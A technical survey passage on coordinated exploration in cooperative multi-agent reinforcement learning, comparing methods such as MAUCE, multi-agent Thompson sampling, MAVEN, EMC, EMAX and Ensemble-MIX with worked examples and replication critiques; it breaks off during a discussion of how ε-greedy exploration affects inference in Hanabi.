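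Bargiacchi, Verstraeten and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate with Coordination Graphs in Repeated Single-Stage Multi-Agent Decision Problems*, apply this idea to coordination graphs. Their algorithm, MAUCE, scores each joint action by its estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the team plays the joint action with the highest total:

$$\sum_{e} \hat\mu_e(\mathbf{a}_e) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(t\,|\mathcal{A}|)}{2} \sum_{e} \frac{r_e^2}{n_e(\mathbf{a}_e)}}$$

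Here $e$ runs over the groups of agents that share a payoff, $\hat\mu_e$ is the average payoff the group has received for its actions $\mathbf{a}_e$, $n_e$ is the number of times it has tried them, and $r_e$ is its largest possible payoff. The number of steps so far is $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of joint actions.

For the 4×4 table, with payoffs that could be as high as 15, the bonus after 1,000 steps is about $33/\sqrt{n}$. The rule keeps returning to a pair until its total falls below that of the best pair. In the first 1,000 steps it would try each worthless pair about 6 times, (1, 3) about 70 times and the best pair about 700 times. About 37 steps would earn nothing, compared with about 255 under per-agent randomisation at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Per-agent randomisation would also continue to produce such steps at the same rate indefinitely, while the confidence-bound rule would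 try the poor pairs less and less often.

Ordinary variable elimination cannot maximise this score, because the bonus is the square root of a sum over all the groups and does not split into one part per group. An agent's best response may depend on how uncertain the rest of the team's payoffs are. Suppose an agent that is about to leave the graph has two options. The first has an estimated payoff of 10 and adds 1 to the sum under the square root. The second has an estimate of 9 and adds 5. If the rest of the team adds nothing to that sum, the totals are $10 + \sqrt{1} = 11$ and $9 + \sqrt{5} \approx 11.2$, so the second option is better. If the rest adds 20, the totals are $10 + \sqrt{21} \approx 14.6$ and $9 + \sqrt{25} = 14$, so the first is better. MAUCE's version of elimination therefore keeps a list of candidates for each combination of the neighbours' actions, and discards a candidate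 only once it cannot be part of the best total. The lists can become long, which makes elimination slower than for plain payoffs.

Bargiacchi and colleagues proved that the regret grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and only in proportion to the number of agents. A standard bandit method that treated each joint action as a separate option would have to try every one at least once. In experiments that included a simulated wind farm, MAUCE did much better than sparse cooperative Q-learning and a general method for combinatorial bandits. Wind farms suit this kind of graph because a turbine slows the wind only for the few turbines behind it.

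The optimistic starting values that Kok and Vlassis gave their predators in 2004 work on a similar principle without any statistics.

### Thompson sampling over local payoffs

In Thompson sampling, the learner keeps a probability distribution for each unknown payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and acts as if the drawn values were true. It explores options it knows little about because their draws vary widely, and it stops exploring an option once its draws are rarely the highest.

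Verstraeten and colleagues extended it to coordination graphs in *Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures* (2019). At each step:

1. For every group of agents that shares a payoff and for every combination of its actions, the team draws a value from the current distribution of that payoff.
2. Variable elimination finds the joint action with the highest total of drawn values.
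3. The team plays it, and each group observes its own payoff and updates the distribution for the actions it played.

This method adds noise before selection, and the noise shrinks separately for each entry as the team gathers data. Maximisation is also simpler than with confidence bounds, because the drawn values are ordinary numbers that the team can add up edge by edge. In experiments by Verstraeten and colleagues, the method had lower regret than MAUCE on two synthetic problems and a third with Poisson-distributed payoffs. They also applied it to controlling a wind farm.

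The noise in a pair's draw shrinks as the team tries that pair more often. Suppose a pair with average payoff $\hat\mu$ after $n$ trials has a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $25/(n+1)$. After 100 trials of (3, 2) and 4 of (1, 3), the draw for (1, 3) is higher in about 12% of steps. If the team has tried (1, 3) 25 times instead, this happens in only 0.7% of steps. A worthless pair that the team has tried once has a higher draw than (3, 2) in about 0.04% of steps, so a single trial is almost enough to rule it out.

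*Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse Hypergraphs* (2023) studies a variant that draws a random value for each entry only with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise uses the average. These random choices are independent, as in per-agent randomisation, but they don't disrupt coordination because elimination then chooses the agents' actions jointly from the resulting values. The paper proves regret bounds that hold for any fixed set of true payoffs, not only on average over the payoffs the learner considered likely beforehand.

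Both bandit methods need each group's payoff as a separate observation. A team that receives only one total reward, as in most of the deep learning benchmarks, would first have to work out how much of it came from each edge. The methods also count trials of each payoff entry, which has no direct equivalent when a neural network estimates the payoffs from observations that never repeat exactly. Finally, they assume that the coordination graph is correct. Bargiacchi (2025), in a doctoral thesis on learning with few interactions, treats the graph as prior knowledge about which agents can affect each other. If that knowledge is wrong, the team will explore the wrong combinations.

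### When the payoffs are still wrong

All the calculations for the softmax and the payoff noise assumed that the team already knew the payoffs. Early in training it doesn't, and a procedure that follows its own estimates can neglect exactly the pair it most needs to try. Suppose the team has correct estimates for every entry of the 4×4 table except (3, 2), which it has never tried and which still has its starting value of 0. The greedy choice is then (1, 3), worth 9.29. The share of steps in which each method tries (3, 2) is:

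| Method | Share of steps that try (3, 2) |
|---|---|
| Per-agent randomisation, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.25% |
| One draw for the team, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.25% |
| Softmax over joint actions, $T = 2$ | 0.30% |
| Gaussian noise on the payoffs, standard deviation 0.9 | less than one in a trillion steps |
| Thompson sampling, variance $25/(n+1)$, 100 trials of every other pair | about 3% |
| Confidence bounds | at once |

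The softmax does hardly better than separate random actions here, and the fixed Gaussian noise does far worse. Both explore pairs that already look good. The uncertainty-based methods find the best pair quickly because they distinguish an untried entry from one that has returned 0 many times.

Starting with a high temperature or large noise reduces the problem because the choices are then nearly uniform, and the designer can lower both as the estimates improve. The team can also play a uniformly random joint action in a small share of steps and a softmax draw in the rest. If that share is 10%, the team tries (3, 2) in at least 0.6% of steps whatever its current estimates are, and the agents need only a shared seed to coordinate the random steps.

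### Cycles, and the cost of the messages

Exploration that uses max-plus is also subject to its errors on graphs with cycles, so some of the agents' actions do not fit together. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding the greedy joint action on a general graph is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be within a constant ratio of the best. Regret bounds that assume an exact maximum therefore do not carry over to a team running max-plus on a dense graph.

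Sampling a joint action is harder than maximising. Variable elimination can sample exactly from the softmax but can be too slow on dense graphs, and the version of max-plus that adds instead of maximising gives only approximate probabilities for each agent's actions separately. If the agents sampled independently from those probabilities, the mismatches that occurred in 49% of steps in the 4×4 example would return. The agents could sample one at a time and rerun the message passing after each draw, but a team of ten would then need ten runs per step.

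Yang and colleagues restrict the graph to types on which exact maximisation is fast, and let the team choose a suitable graph for each situation. On a tree, drawing an exact softmax sample is also fast. But a sparse graph may lack an edge that matters, which may be why some of Böhmer and colleagues' sparse-graph runs failed. Noise on the payoffs can't fix this, because it coordinates agents only along the edges that exist.

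Exploring jointly often requires no extra communication. A team that chooses its greedy joint action by passing messages already sends them at every step. It can explore by adding noise to the payoffs beforehand, provided that the two agents on each edge use the same random numbers, which a shared seed ensures. If each agent can run the whole procedure on its own copy, a shared seed also lets the agents explore together without any messages. Per-agent randomisation still has an advantage if messages sometimes get lost, because an agent can always choose a random action without hearing from anyone.

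### Choosing a method for a given task

Drawing random actions separately for each agent does less harm than the 4×4 example suggests if the purpose is only to learn the payoffs. In the 12-agent game, a particular pair of non-greedy actions on an edge would come up about 37 times in 15,000 steps with separate draws, and about 187 times with a single draw for the team. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a fixed payoff, 37 updates close all but 0.03% of the gap between an estimate and its target. The sparse learners came close to the best possible reward in that game, probably with a single draw for the team. Böhmer and colleagues built DCG on the PyMARL library, which by default randomises each agent separately, and DCG with a complete graph still solved their hunting game. Random actions that break up good pairs lower the reward during training, but a value function that stores pairs separately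 can still learn from them.

Separate draws are therefore a reasonable default in a simulator, where a lost step wastes only computing time, as long as a good alternative needs at most two agents to change at once and the team tries enough pairs while $\varepsilon$ is high. They are less suitable for real robots or live equipment, where any mismatch may mean a dropped load. They are also a poor choice once the team has found a good joint action and the next better one requires four or five agents to switch together. In the ring, this made a more than thousandfold difference.

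For very small teams, a designer can skip the inference procedure and list every joint action. Three agents with 25 actions each have 15,625 joint actions, while ten rounds of max-sum in CG-CMARL take about 18,750 operations for the same team. Listing is therefore no slower, and it lets the team sample exactly from the softmax even if the coordination graph has cycles. With six agents, the number of joint actions rises to 244 million.

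On larger graphs with few cycles, elimination makes it feasible to sample exactly from the softmax distribution. This sampling suits the later part of training, when the estimates are good enough to show which alternatives deserve more data. On dense graphs, the practical choice is to add noise to the payoffs before running max-sum, with the noise scaled to the spread of the payoffs and some joint actions drawn uniformly at random to cover entries that the estimates wrongly rate as poor. Thompson sampling is better when the same decision recurs, each group of agents can observe its own payoff and every trial is costly, as in adjusting the turbines of a wind farm. Confidence bounds suit the same setting and guarantee regret that is logarithmic in the number of steps, but their elimination step takes more computation.

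## Coordinating exploration among agents that must act alone

Exploration methods for coordination graphs require agents either to exchange messages at every step or to each run the whole procedure on the same inputs. A team that runs VDN or QMIX usually can do neither while acting, because each agent knows only its own history. The agents can still agree on something before they act. Depending on the method, they need to share a stream of random numbers, a single number per episode, or only the networks they received from training.

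### A common random seed

Agents that share a random seed and keep the same count of time steps can each compute the team's next random draw, as the joint learners of Kok and Vlassis do. They cite Vlassis (2003), *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI*, for the idea. In centralised training the simulator records every agent's actions and rewards, so the agents need only the seed.

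The seed can be used for team-level randomisation, but this does not scale to large teams. Because the agents know each other's random numbers, they can also agree on who explores. Suppose there are ten agents with five actions each, and in 40% of steps the generator picks two agents to act at random while the other eight act greedily. The team then has as many steps without any random action as it has under per-agent randomisation at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A particular pair of non-greedy actions by two particular agents, with the others acting greedily, comes up once in about 2,800 steps, compared with once in 13,900 under per-agent randomisation. If the generator picks three agents at a time, a particular deviation by three comes up once in 37,500 steps, compared with once in 1.3 million.

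A shared seed can also change what agents learn with a restricted team value. In the 3×3 game where (A, A) gives a reward of 10.4 and C is safe, suppose both agents always draw the same action. The data then contain only (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), and a sum of utilities fits all three rewards exactly if each agent's utility is 5.2 for A and 5 for B and C. If both agents' utilities start equal, both learn to choose A. As in MESA's climb game, this works only if the designer knows that the agents' actions match in the best joint action.

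The random numbers don't depend on what the agents see, so they may lead two robots to lift when one of them is nowhere near the crate. If an agent restarts and loses count of the steps, its draws also stop matching its teammates'.

Agents that learn about the same environment in parallel need different seeds rather than a common one, because two agents that try the same thing waste effort. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) give each agent its own seed, which shapes its guess about how the environment works. They argue that efficient exploration by such a team needs diversity, adaptivity to new data, and commitment to a course of action. Commitment matters just as much for agents that depend on each other. Suppose two agents with five actions each must make ten particular joint moves in a row to reach a reward at the end of a corridor. If both act completely at random, they succeed about once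 in 95 trillion attempts. If the team instead picks one of 16 behaviours at random at the start of each episode, and one of them leads down the corridor, it reaches the reward about once in 16 episodes.

### MAVEN: one shared choice per episode

MAVEN, short for multi-agent variational exploration, applies this kind of committed exploration to QMIX. Mahajan and colleagues give the team a latent variable $z$, an input that has no meaning until training gives it one. In their experiments $z$ takes one of 16 values. Each value changes the agents' utilities, so the team has 16 monotonic team values, which share most of their network weights. Training runs as follows:

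1. At the start of an episode, a small network called the latent policy reads the initial state $s_0$ and draws $z$.
2. Every agent receives $z$, and a hypernetwork turns it into weights that modify the agent's utilities.
3. The agents keep the same $z$ for the whole episode. Each picks its own highest-utility action, apart from the usual ε-greedy noise.
4. The learner stores the episode and updates the agents' networks and the mixing network with QMIX's loss, with $z$ held fixed.
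5. It updates the latent policy on the total reward of the episode, so that values of $z$ that earn more come up more often.

A monotonic value function allows each agent only one ranking of its actions, but conditioning it on $z$ allows a different ranking for each value of $z$. In the matching game, one value of $z$ can make both agents go left and another can make both go right. The latent policy learns to prefer left because going left earns 10 and going right earns 8. The choice between left and right then no longer depends on how well a single monotonic value function fits the payoffs.

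Nothing so far stops all 16 values of $z$ from producing the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore also maximises the mutual information between $z$ and the episode, which measures how much an observer of the episode learns about $z$. The exact quantity is too hard to compute, so another network, the discriminator $q_v$, tries to guess $z$ from the episode. Its success gives a lower bound:

$$\mathcal{J}_V = \mathcal{H}(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_v(z \mid \sigma(\tau))\big]$$

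Here $\mathcal{H}(z)$ is the entropy of $z$, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The term $\sigma(\tau)$ is the record of the episode, with each agent's utilities converted into action probabilities so that the learner can adjust them by gradient ascent. With 16 equally likely values, $\mathcal{H}(z) = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$. If every $z$ leads to the same behaviour, the discriminator can only guess, which contributes $\ln(1/16) \approx -2.77$, and the bound is 0. If it gives the correct $z$ a probability of 90%, the bound is 2.67. The full objective combines the three parts:

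$$\max\; \mathcal{J}_{RL} + \lambda_{MI}\,\mathcal{J}_V - \lambda_{QL}\,\mathcal{L}_{QL}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{RL}$ is the latent policy's expected reward, $\mathcal{L}_{QL}$ is the Q-learning loss, and the two $\lambda$ are weights.

After training, the team still draws a $z$ at the start of every episode. The latent policy needs the initial state to choose $z$, and perhaps no single agent can see that state. Something that can see it must then tell the agents which $z$ to use, which takes only four bits. If the policy ignored the state, the agents could draw the same $z$ from a common seed without any message.

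### MAVEN's matrix game and StarCraft results

The 10-step matrix game tests both the agents' commitment and the effect of the monotonic restriction. Two agents play a chain of matrix games, and a reward of zero ends the episode. No monotonic value function can represent the first state, where the agents' joint choice sends them in one of two directions. The best plan starts with one joint action and switches to a different one at the last step, for a total reward of 13. Over 100,000 training steps and 20 random initialisations, MAVEN's median return reached 13, while QMIX's stayed at 10.

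The exploration schedule probably explains part of QMIX's failure. Every method annealed $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 over the first 100 steps, or about ten full episodes. If each agent has two actions and the team has settled on the wrong first actions, then at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ both agents switch together in one episode out of 40,000 on average. The whole run has room for only about 10,000 full episodes. The result therefore shows that MAVEN can escape a bad choice with almost no random actions, but it does not show how QMIX would do with a slower schedule.

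Mahajan and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on each StarCraft II map. MAVEN had clearly the highest median win rate on two very hard maps, one called corridor and another where six long-range units face eight melee units. On easier maps it did about as well as QMIX. They also built a map with two corridors to the enemy and closed the shorter one after 5 million steps. QMIX never recovered, but MAVEN soon used the long corridor, presumably because one value of $z$ still led agents to take it.

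On a smaller corridor map, MAVEN did worse when it drew $z$ uniformly instead of from the learned latent policy, and removing the mutual-information term as well made it worse still. Adding more values of $z$ did not reliably help, since each value then received less training.

### EMC: a bonus for situations that are hard to predict

The remaining methods don't require the agents to share anything while they act. They change what the agents learn or how each agent scores its own actions.

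Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, add a bonus to the team's reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their method, EMC, trains a separate copy of VDN on the environment's rewards alone, which yields utilities $Q_i^{ext}$ for each agent. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those utilities from the agent's history. The bonus is the average gap between the two:

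$$r^{int} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, \cdot) - Q_i^{ext}(h_i, \cdot) \big\rVert_2$$

If the predictor misses one agent's utilities by 0.6 and the other's by 0.2, the bonus is 0.4. The learner multiplies the bonus by a weight and adds it to the reward in the temporal-difference target, so the greedy actions themselves lead the team towards unfamiliar situations. As the team revisits a situation, the predictor improves and the bonus shrinks.

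Zheng and colleagues predict utilities instead of observations because, when the team value is a sum of the agents' utilities, each utility averages over what the teammates do. A utility therefore changes when a teammate's behaviour starts to matter, and the bonus stays high in states where this happens. EMC also keeps a table of up to a million states, with the best return the team has achieved from each, and pulls the team value towards those returns.

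The main illustration is a game on an 11 × 12 grid, where a wall separates two agents that cannot see each other until both are near their goal cells. The team earns 10 if both arrive at the same moment and pays a penalty $p$ if only one does. Without a penalty, VDN and QMIX quickly learned to win. With $p = 2$, only the versions of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with EMC's bonus won, over six random seeds. QPLEX with an ordinary curiosity bonus failed, whether the bonus rewarded unfamiliar global states or unfamiliar local histories.

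The advantage was smaller on 17 StarCraft II maps. EMC was clearly best on six, tied for best on eight and fell behind on three. Zheng and colleagues also tested EMC without the curiosity bonus. It did just as well on the easier maps they tried but failed on a very hard one.

The table of best returns makes EMC optimistic, like distributed Q-learning, so random events can mislead it. When Zheng and colleagues replaced a share of the agents' moves in the grid game with random ones, EMC still won at up to 20% but struggled at 30%.

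### EMAX: exploring where estimates disagree

Lifting a heavy object pays only if a partner lifts too, so the returns from lifting vary with what the partner does. The returns from walking across an empty floor do not. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to direct exploration. Their method, EMAX, trains five utility functions from different random starting weights and on different samples of the data. Where returns vary, the five estimates take longer to agree. During training each agent picks the action with the highest sum of average and disagreement:

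$$a_i = \arg\max_{a} \Big[ Q_i^{mean}(h_i, a) + \beta\, Q_i^{std}(h_i, a) \Big]$$

Suppose the five estimates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for moving, and 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for lifting. The averages are 1.0 and 0.9, and the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.73. With $\beta = 0.3$, lifting scores 1.12 and moving 1.02, so the agent tries to lift. With $\beta = 0.1$, it moves instead. All the agents use the same five networks, so a partner in a similar position tends to try lifting at the same moment, which rarely happens when each agent picks random actions separately.

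EMAX also averages the five estimates to compute the temporal-difference targets, which makes training more stable. After training, the agents choose their actions by majority vote among the five estimates.

Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX and tested them on 21 tasks, with five runs each. The tasks came from foraging, warehouse and particle-world games, and from a game in which all the agents must push a boulder in the same direction at once. EMAX raised final returns by an average of 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for VDN and 538% for QMIX, with improvements on 18, 16 and 20 of the tasks respectively. The gain for QMIX is so large because plain QMIX earned nothing on several tasks. On the boulder task with four agents, only the EMAX versions of VDN and QMIX earned any positive reward.

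Only part of EMAX's improvement comes from exploration. Schäfer and colleagues replaced the disagreement rule with ε-greedy and kept the rest. Returns fell a lot in a foraging task that often needs cooperation, but hardly at all in a game where agents spread out over landmarks. When they removed the averaged targets instead, every algorithm did worse on both tasks. QMIX still did poorly with EMAX in the warehouse, where rewards are very rare. Independent learners with EMAX did best in the larger warehouses.

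### Ensemble-MIX: disagreement without the noise

Estimates can also disagree because teammates behave erratically, and exploration cannot remove that disagreement. Danino and Shimkin (2025), in *ENSEMBLE-MIX*, show this with taxis that hand over passengers on an 8 × 8 grid. The route crosses a busy road, and whenever two taxis are on the road together, there is a random reward or penalty. Most of the variance in the estimates came from the road, so an agent that used variance to guide its exploration would keep returning there.

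Their method uses kurtosis instead, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few estimates lie far from the rest. If nine of ten estimates are 5 and one is 8, the variance is 0.81 and the kurtosis is 8.1. If five are 3.5 and five are 6.5, the variance rises to 2.25 but the kurtosis falls to 1. When Danino and Shimkin made agents in a hunting game act more randomly, the variance rose by 44% and the kurtosis by 3.9%. One drawback is that kurtosis ignores scale, so ten estimates that differ by a thousandth can score as high as ten that differ by a hundred.

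Ensemble-MIX trains ten critics and an explicit policy for each agent. The policy scores each action, and the method adds $\beta$ times that action's kurtosis before converting the scores into probabilities. Each agent still uses ε-greedy noise as well. Danino and Shimkin tested the method with seven seeds on 13 StarCraft II maps and several other games. On MMM2, a hard map with mixed unit types, the full method scored 0.94. It scored 0.83 without the kurtosis term, 0.80 with variance instead of kurtosis, and 0.67 with five critics instead of ten.

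The size of the kurtosis effect is hard to explain. Danino and Shimkin prove that the shift changes an action's probability by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the highest and lowest kurtosis. The kurtosis of ten numbers lies between 1 and about 8.1, and their table of settings lists $\beta = 0.001$. At that value, the shift can change an action's probability by at most about 0.7% of its original value. Either the experiments used a larger $\beta$, or most of the 11-point gain has some other cause.

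### Replication, tuning and cost

The exploration methods do much worse when other researchers run them. Zheng and colleagues found that MAVEN failed in the hunting game with penalties and came last on five StarCraft II maps. Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, report that it failed completely on the map with six units against eight, one of the two maps where Mahajan and colleagues had found it clearly ahead. Schäfer and colleagues found that MAVEN and EMC earned no reward on several foraging tasks with rare rewards.

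Uneven tuning accounts for some of this. Zheng and colleagues gave EMC's bonus a weight of 0.05 on three very hard maps and 0.0001 on the others, while the competing methods kept their default settings. Mahajan and colleagues used grid search to tune MAVEN's mutual-information weight and chose 1 for the matrix game and 0.001 for StarCraft II. A user with a new task has no tuned weight to start from. When Schäfer and colleagues ran MAVEN and EMC, they kept the original values for the settings specific to each method, although those values had not been chosen for foraging or warehouse tasks.

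The comparison between EMAX and the plain algorithms is the fairest. In foraging, Schäfer and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each plain algorithm, including two annealing schedules for $\varepsilon$, and 24 for each version with EMAX. Danino and Shimkin used one group of settings for all their experiments and ran the competing methods' official code. They left out EMAX because its code was unreleased, and they did not test against MAVEN or EMC, so there is no direct comparison between their method and the other exploration methods.

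MAVEN's gains in the matrix game and EMC's in the grid game depend most on the design of the games, which were built so that agents lose the reward or are penalized if they fail to coordinate. The benefit of directed exploration appears mainly on the hardest of the standard StarCraft II maps. EMAX has the broadest support because its 21 tasks came from existing environments, although all of them reward cooperation.

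AIR trains a classifier to recognise which agent produced a given history. Each agent then favours actions that make it harder to recognise, which breaks its habits, or easier, which pushes the agents into different roles. The choice depends on the sign of a weight that the method adjusts during training. AIR had the best win rate on five of six hard maps. A well-chosen $\varepsilon$ schedule may capture some of the same benefit. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ran QMIX with $\varepsilon$ annealed over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000. The longer schedule helped on the map with six units against eight but made QMIX fail completely on corridor. In the Weighted QMIX experiments, though, a longer schedule helped QMIX on corridor. Results on a single map clearly depend on implementation details that the papers do not hold constant.

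The methods also differ in what they cost:

| Method | Shared while acting | Extra computation | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common seed | Seed and step count | Almost none | Who explores, and how often |
| MAVEN | One number per episode | Latent policy, and a discriminator that reads whole episodes | Number of values of $z$, weights for the mutual information and the policy's entropy |
| EMC | Nothing | Second set of utility networks, predictor, table of a million states | Weight and decay of the bonus, weight of the table, threshold for treating two states as the same |
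| EMAX | Nothing | 90% to 97% more training time, and five networks per decision | $\beta$, number of networks |
| Ensemble-MIX | Nothing | Memory for ten critics | $\beta$, number of critics, type of kurtosis |

Zheng and colleagues report that each StarCraft II task took 20 to 30 hours on one graphics processor with EMC, but they give no time without it. Schäfer and colleagues timed 10,000 steps of a foraging task, which took 17.7 seconds with plain QMIX, 33.7 with EMAX's five networks and 48.7 with eight. Eight networks did no better than five in the warehouse task where the paper compared ensemble sizes. Since EMAX with five networks nearly doubles the training time, a designer short of computing time could instead train plain QMIX twice, with a different $\varepsilon$ schedule each time, and keep the better team.

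## Exploring when agents act in sequence, read each other's actions, or produce text

On a coordination graph, random actions do the least damage when they are introduced before the agents work out which actions fit together. When randomness is introduced also determines whether the team learns anything from an exploratory action in other settings where an agent reasons about what its teammates do. The agent may choose after seeing a teammate's action, infer hidden facts from a teammate's move, or write text that a teammate has to use.

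### Acting in a fixed order

Agents that choose one after another can respond to what the earlier agents did. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a team with a directed graph that has no cycles. An arrow from agent 1 to agent 2 means that agent 2 sees agent 1's action before it chooses. If $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose actions agent $i$ sees, the team's policy is

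$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\big(a_i \mid s, a_{N(i)}\big).$$

If every agent sees all earlier actions, the team can produce any distribution over joint actions. But with ten agents and six actions each, the last agent must have a response to about ten million combinations of earlier actions.

Ding and colleagues show that agents acting in sequence don't always need to see every earlier action. Suppose the team value is a sum of payoffs on a coordination graph. Each agent then needs to see the actions of only those earlier agents that share an edge with it or with a later agent. If every agent sees these actions, and no agent can raise the team value by changing its response to any actions it might see, the team's policy is optimal. In a ring of ten agents, each agent needs to see at most two actions, its predecessor's and agent 1's.

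Their smallest example has three agents in a line, with two actions each. The team earns 2 if all three play 0 and 1.2 if all three play 1. If they choose simultaneously and all play 1, no agent gains by switching alone, so the team can stay there forever. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, both followers copy what they see, so agent 1 can earn the team 2 by switching to 0. But the result depends on who sees whose action. If agents 1 and 3 both move first and agent 2 responds to them, the team can again get stuck at 1.2.

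### Random actions early and late in the order

The four-agent ring from the explanation of variable elimination shows how random actions behave in such a team. In that ring, agents 1 and 4 each share payoffs with agents 2 and 3, but not with each other. The backward pass already follows an action dependency graph, because agent 2 responds to agent 1, agent 3 to agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 to its two neighbours, agents 2 and 3. The greedy joint action is A, A, B, B, worth 15. Suppose one agent replaces its action with the other one. The later agents can either keep their original actions or respond to the replacement:

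| Agent that deviates | Later agents keep their actions | Payoff | Later agents respond | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, B, B | 9 | B, B, A, A | 12 |
| 2 | A, B, B, B | 7 | A, B, B, B | 7 |
| 3 | A, A, A, B | 10 | A, A, A, B | 10 |
| 4 | A, A, B, A | 8 | A, A, B, A | 8 |

When agent 1 deviates and the others respond, the team tries its second-best joint action. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this happens in $0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 7.3\%$ of steps, compared with 0.01% if the agents randomise after all of them have chosen. The average payoff during exploration also rises slightly, from 12.6 to 12.9. A deviation by agent 4 still causes a mismatch, because no agent acts after it.

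This benefit requires the program to make each agent's random draw before passing its action to the next agent. Suppose the program instead computes the whole greedy joint action in order and then applies ε-greedy to each agent's part. Whenever agent 1 explores, the later agents will have responded to an action it never carried out, and the team will be back in the second column of the table. Ding and colleagues do not specify how their agents explore. A designer could also give early agents a higher $\varepsilon$ than late ones, since early agents' random actions are more likely to produce joint actions that fit together.

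Acting in order also weakens relative overgeneralisation. In the 3×3 game where A, A gives a reward of 10.4 and C is safe, a partner that mostly played C made A look worse than C at every $\varepsilon$. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action, its best response to A is A, whatever the team played before. If agent 2 still randomises, choosing A gives agent 1 more than the safe 10 on average once $\varepsilon$ falls below 1/9, the same threshold as for a team that already plays A, A. A team that learned to play C during its early random phase can therefore still switch to A, A when $\varepsilon$ is small.

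The theory of Ding and colleagues covers a tabular algorithm in which each agent evaluates an action together with the responses it will cause. Their practical version of QMIX gives each agent a utility that depends on the earlier actions it sees, and the agents maximise these utilities in order. This can miss the greedy joint action, even though the mixing network is monotonic. Suppose agent 1's utility is 1 for A and 0 for B, while agent 2's best utility is 0 after A and 5 after B. If the team value is the sum of the two utilities, agent 1 picks A and the team gets 1, although it could have got 5 if agent 1 had picked B. Monotonicity guarantees that the agents find the greedy joint action only if each action affects a single utility.

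In one-step games on star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, teams with action dependencies reached the best joint action, while teams without them often settled on a worse one. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a simulated network of nine traffic lights, dependencies gave a marginal advantage and faster learning. Ding and colleagues suggest that each light observed too little to use the others' actions well. On the StarCraft II map MMM2, over ten runs, QMIX with a sparse dependency graph beat plain QMIX, but QMIX with a full graph did worse than both, apparently because more inputs need more data.

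### Action-Graph Policies: a shared context, but separate random draws

Acting in order takes time, since the last agent in a ring of ten has to wait for the other nine. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, let agents exchange information about their options and then choose simultaneously. At each step:

1. A shared network encodes every pair of an agent and one of its available actions, using that agent's observation.
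2. Two layers of attention mix these encodings across the whole team.
3. Each agent averages the encodings of its own actions into a vector, its coordination context.
4. Each agent computes its utilities from its own history and this context, and chooses an action by ε-greedy with its own random draw.

No agent sees the others' final choices, so teammates cannot respond when one agent's action is replaced with a random one. In the main test game, six agents each see a private number between 0 and 1, and the team earns +1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. When a team that has learned this perfectly explores at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all six agents choose correctly in 86% of steps. In 13% of steps exactly one agent deviates, so one or three agents act, which is always wrong. Swapping the roles of two agents is the kind of alternative worth testing, but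 it happens in only about 0.45% of steps.

Gupta and colleagues prove that their policies can represent more joint behaviours than independent ones can. In one of their constructions, the team must pick one agent at random to act while the others wait. But the network computes the contexts deterministically, so for a given set of observations the agents' random choices remain independent. Adding random numbers from a common seed to the network's input would let the agents make this choice together.

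After training, the new method succeeded in 95.7% of test episodes, while the other methods ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for DCG. If every agent acts whenever its own number exceeds a common threshold, the best possible rate is 32.9%, reached when each agent acts a third of the time. Much of the gap to QMIX is therefore due to communication, since a QMIX agent knows only its own number, while the coordination contexts carry information about all six. The 32.9% limit does not apply to DCG either, because its agents exchange messages when they act, though Gupta and colleagues attribute its higher rate to randomness and training effects. Without the links between different agents' actions, the new method fell to about the level of the independent baselines.

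Success stayed at about 96% when two agents with similar numbers were penalized for both acting. Across six tasks in which simulated particles move and communicate, the method had the highest final return, averaged over five runs. Its computation grows with the square of the number of agent-action pairs. Ten agents with ten actions each have 100 pairs, so each attention layer compares 10,000 combinations, but the agents don't need to search over joint actions.

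### When a move is also a message

Random actions cause a different problem in the card game Hanabi, where players cooperate to lay out cards in order for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The rules limit hints, so good players also infer information from their partners' choices. For example, if a partner gives a hint about one card, that card is probably playable.

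Such an inference only works if the partner's moves depend on what the partner sees. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive what ε-greedy exploration does to it. Suppose a player has $k$ possible moves, and one of them is the greedy move in a situation with prior probability $p$ and in no other. If the partner sees that move, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the situation holds:

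$$P = \frac{(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k)\,p + (\varepsilon/k)(1-p)}$$

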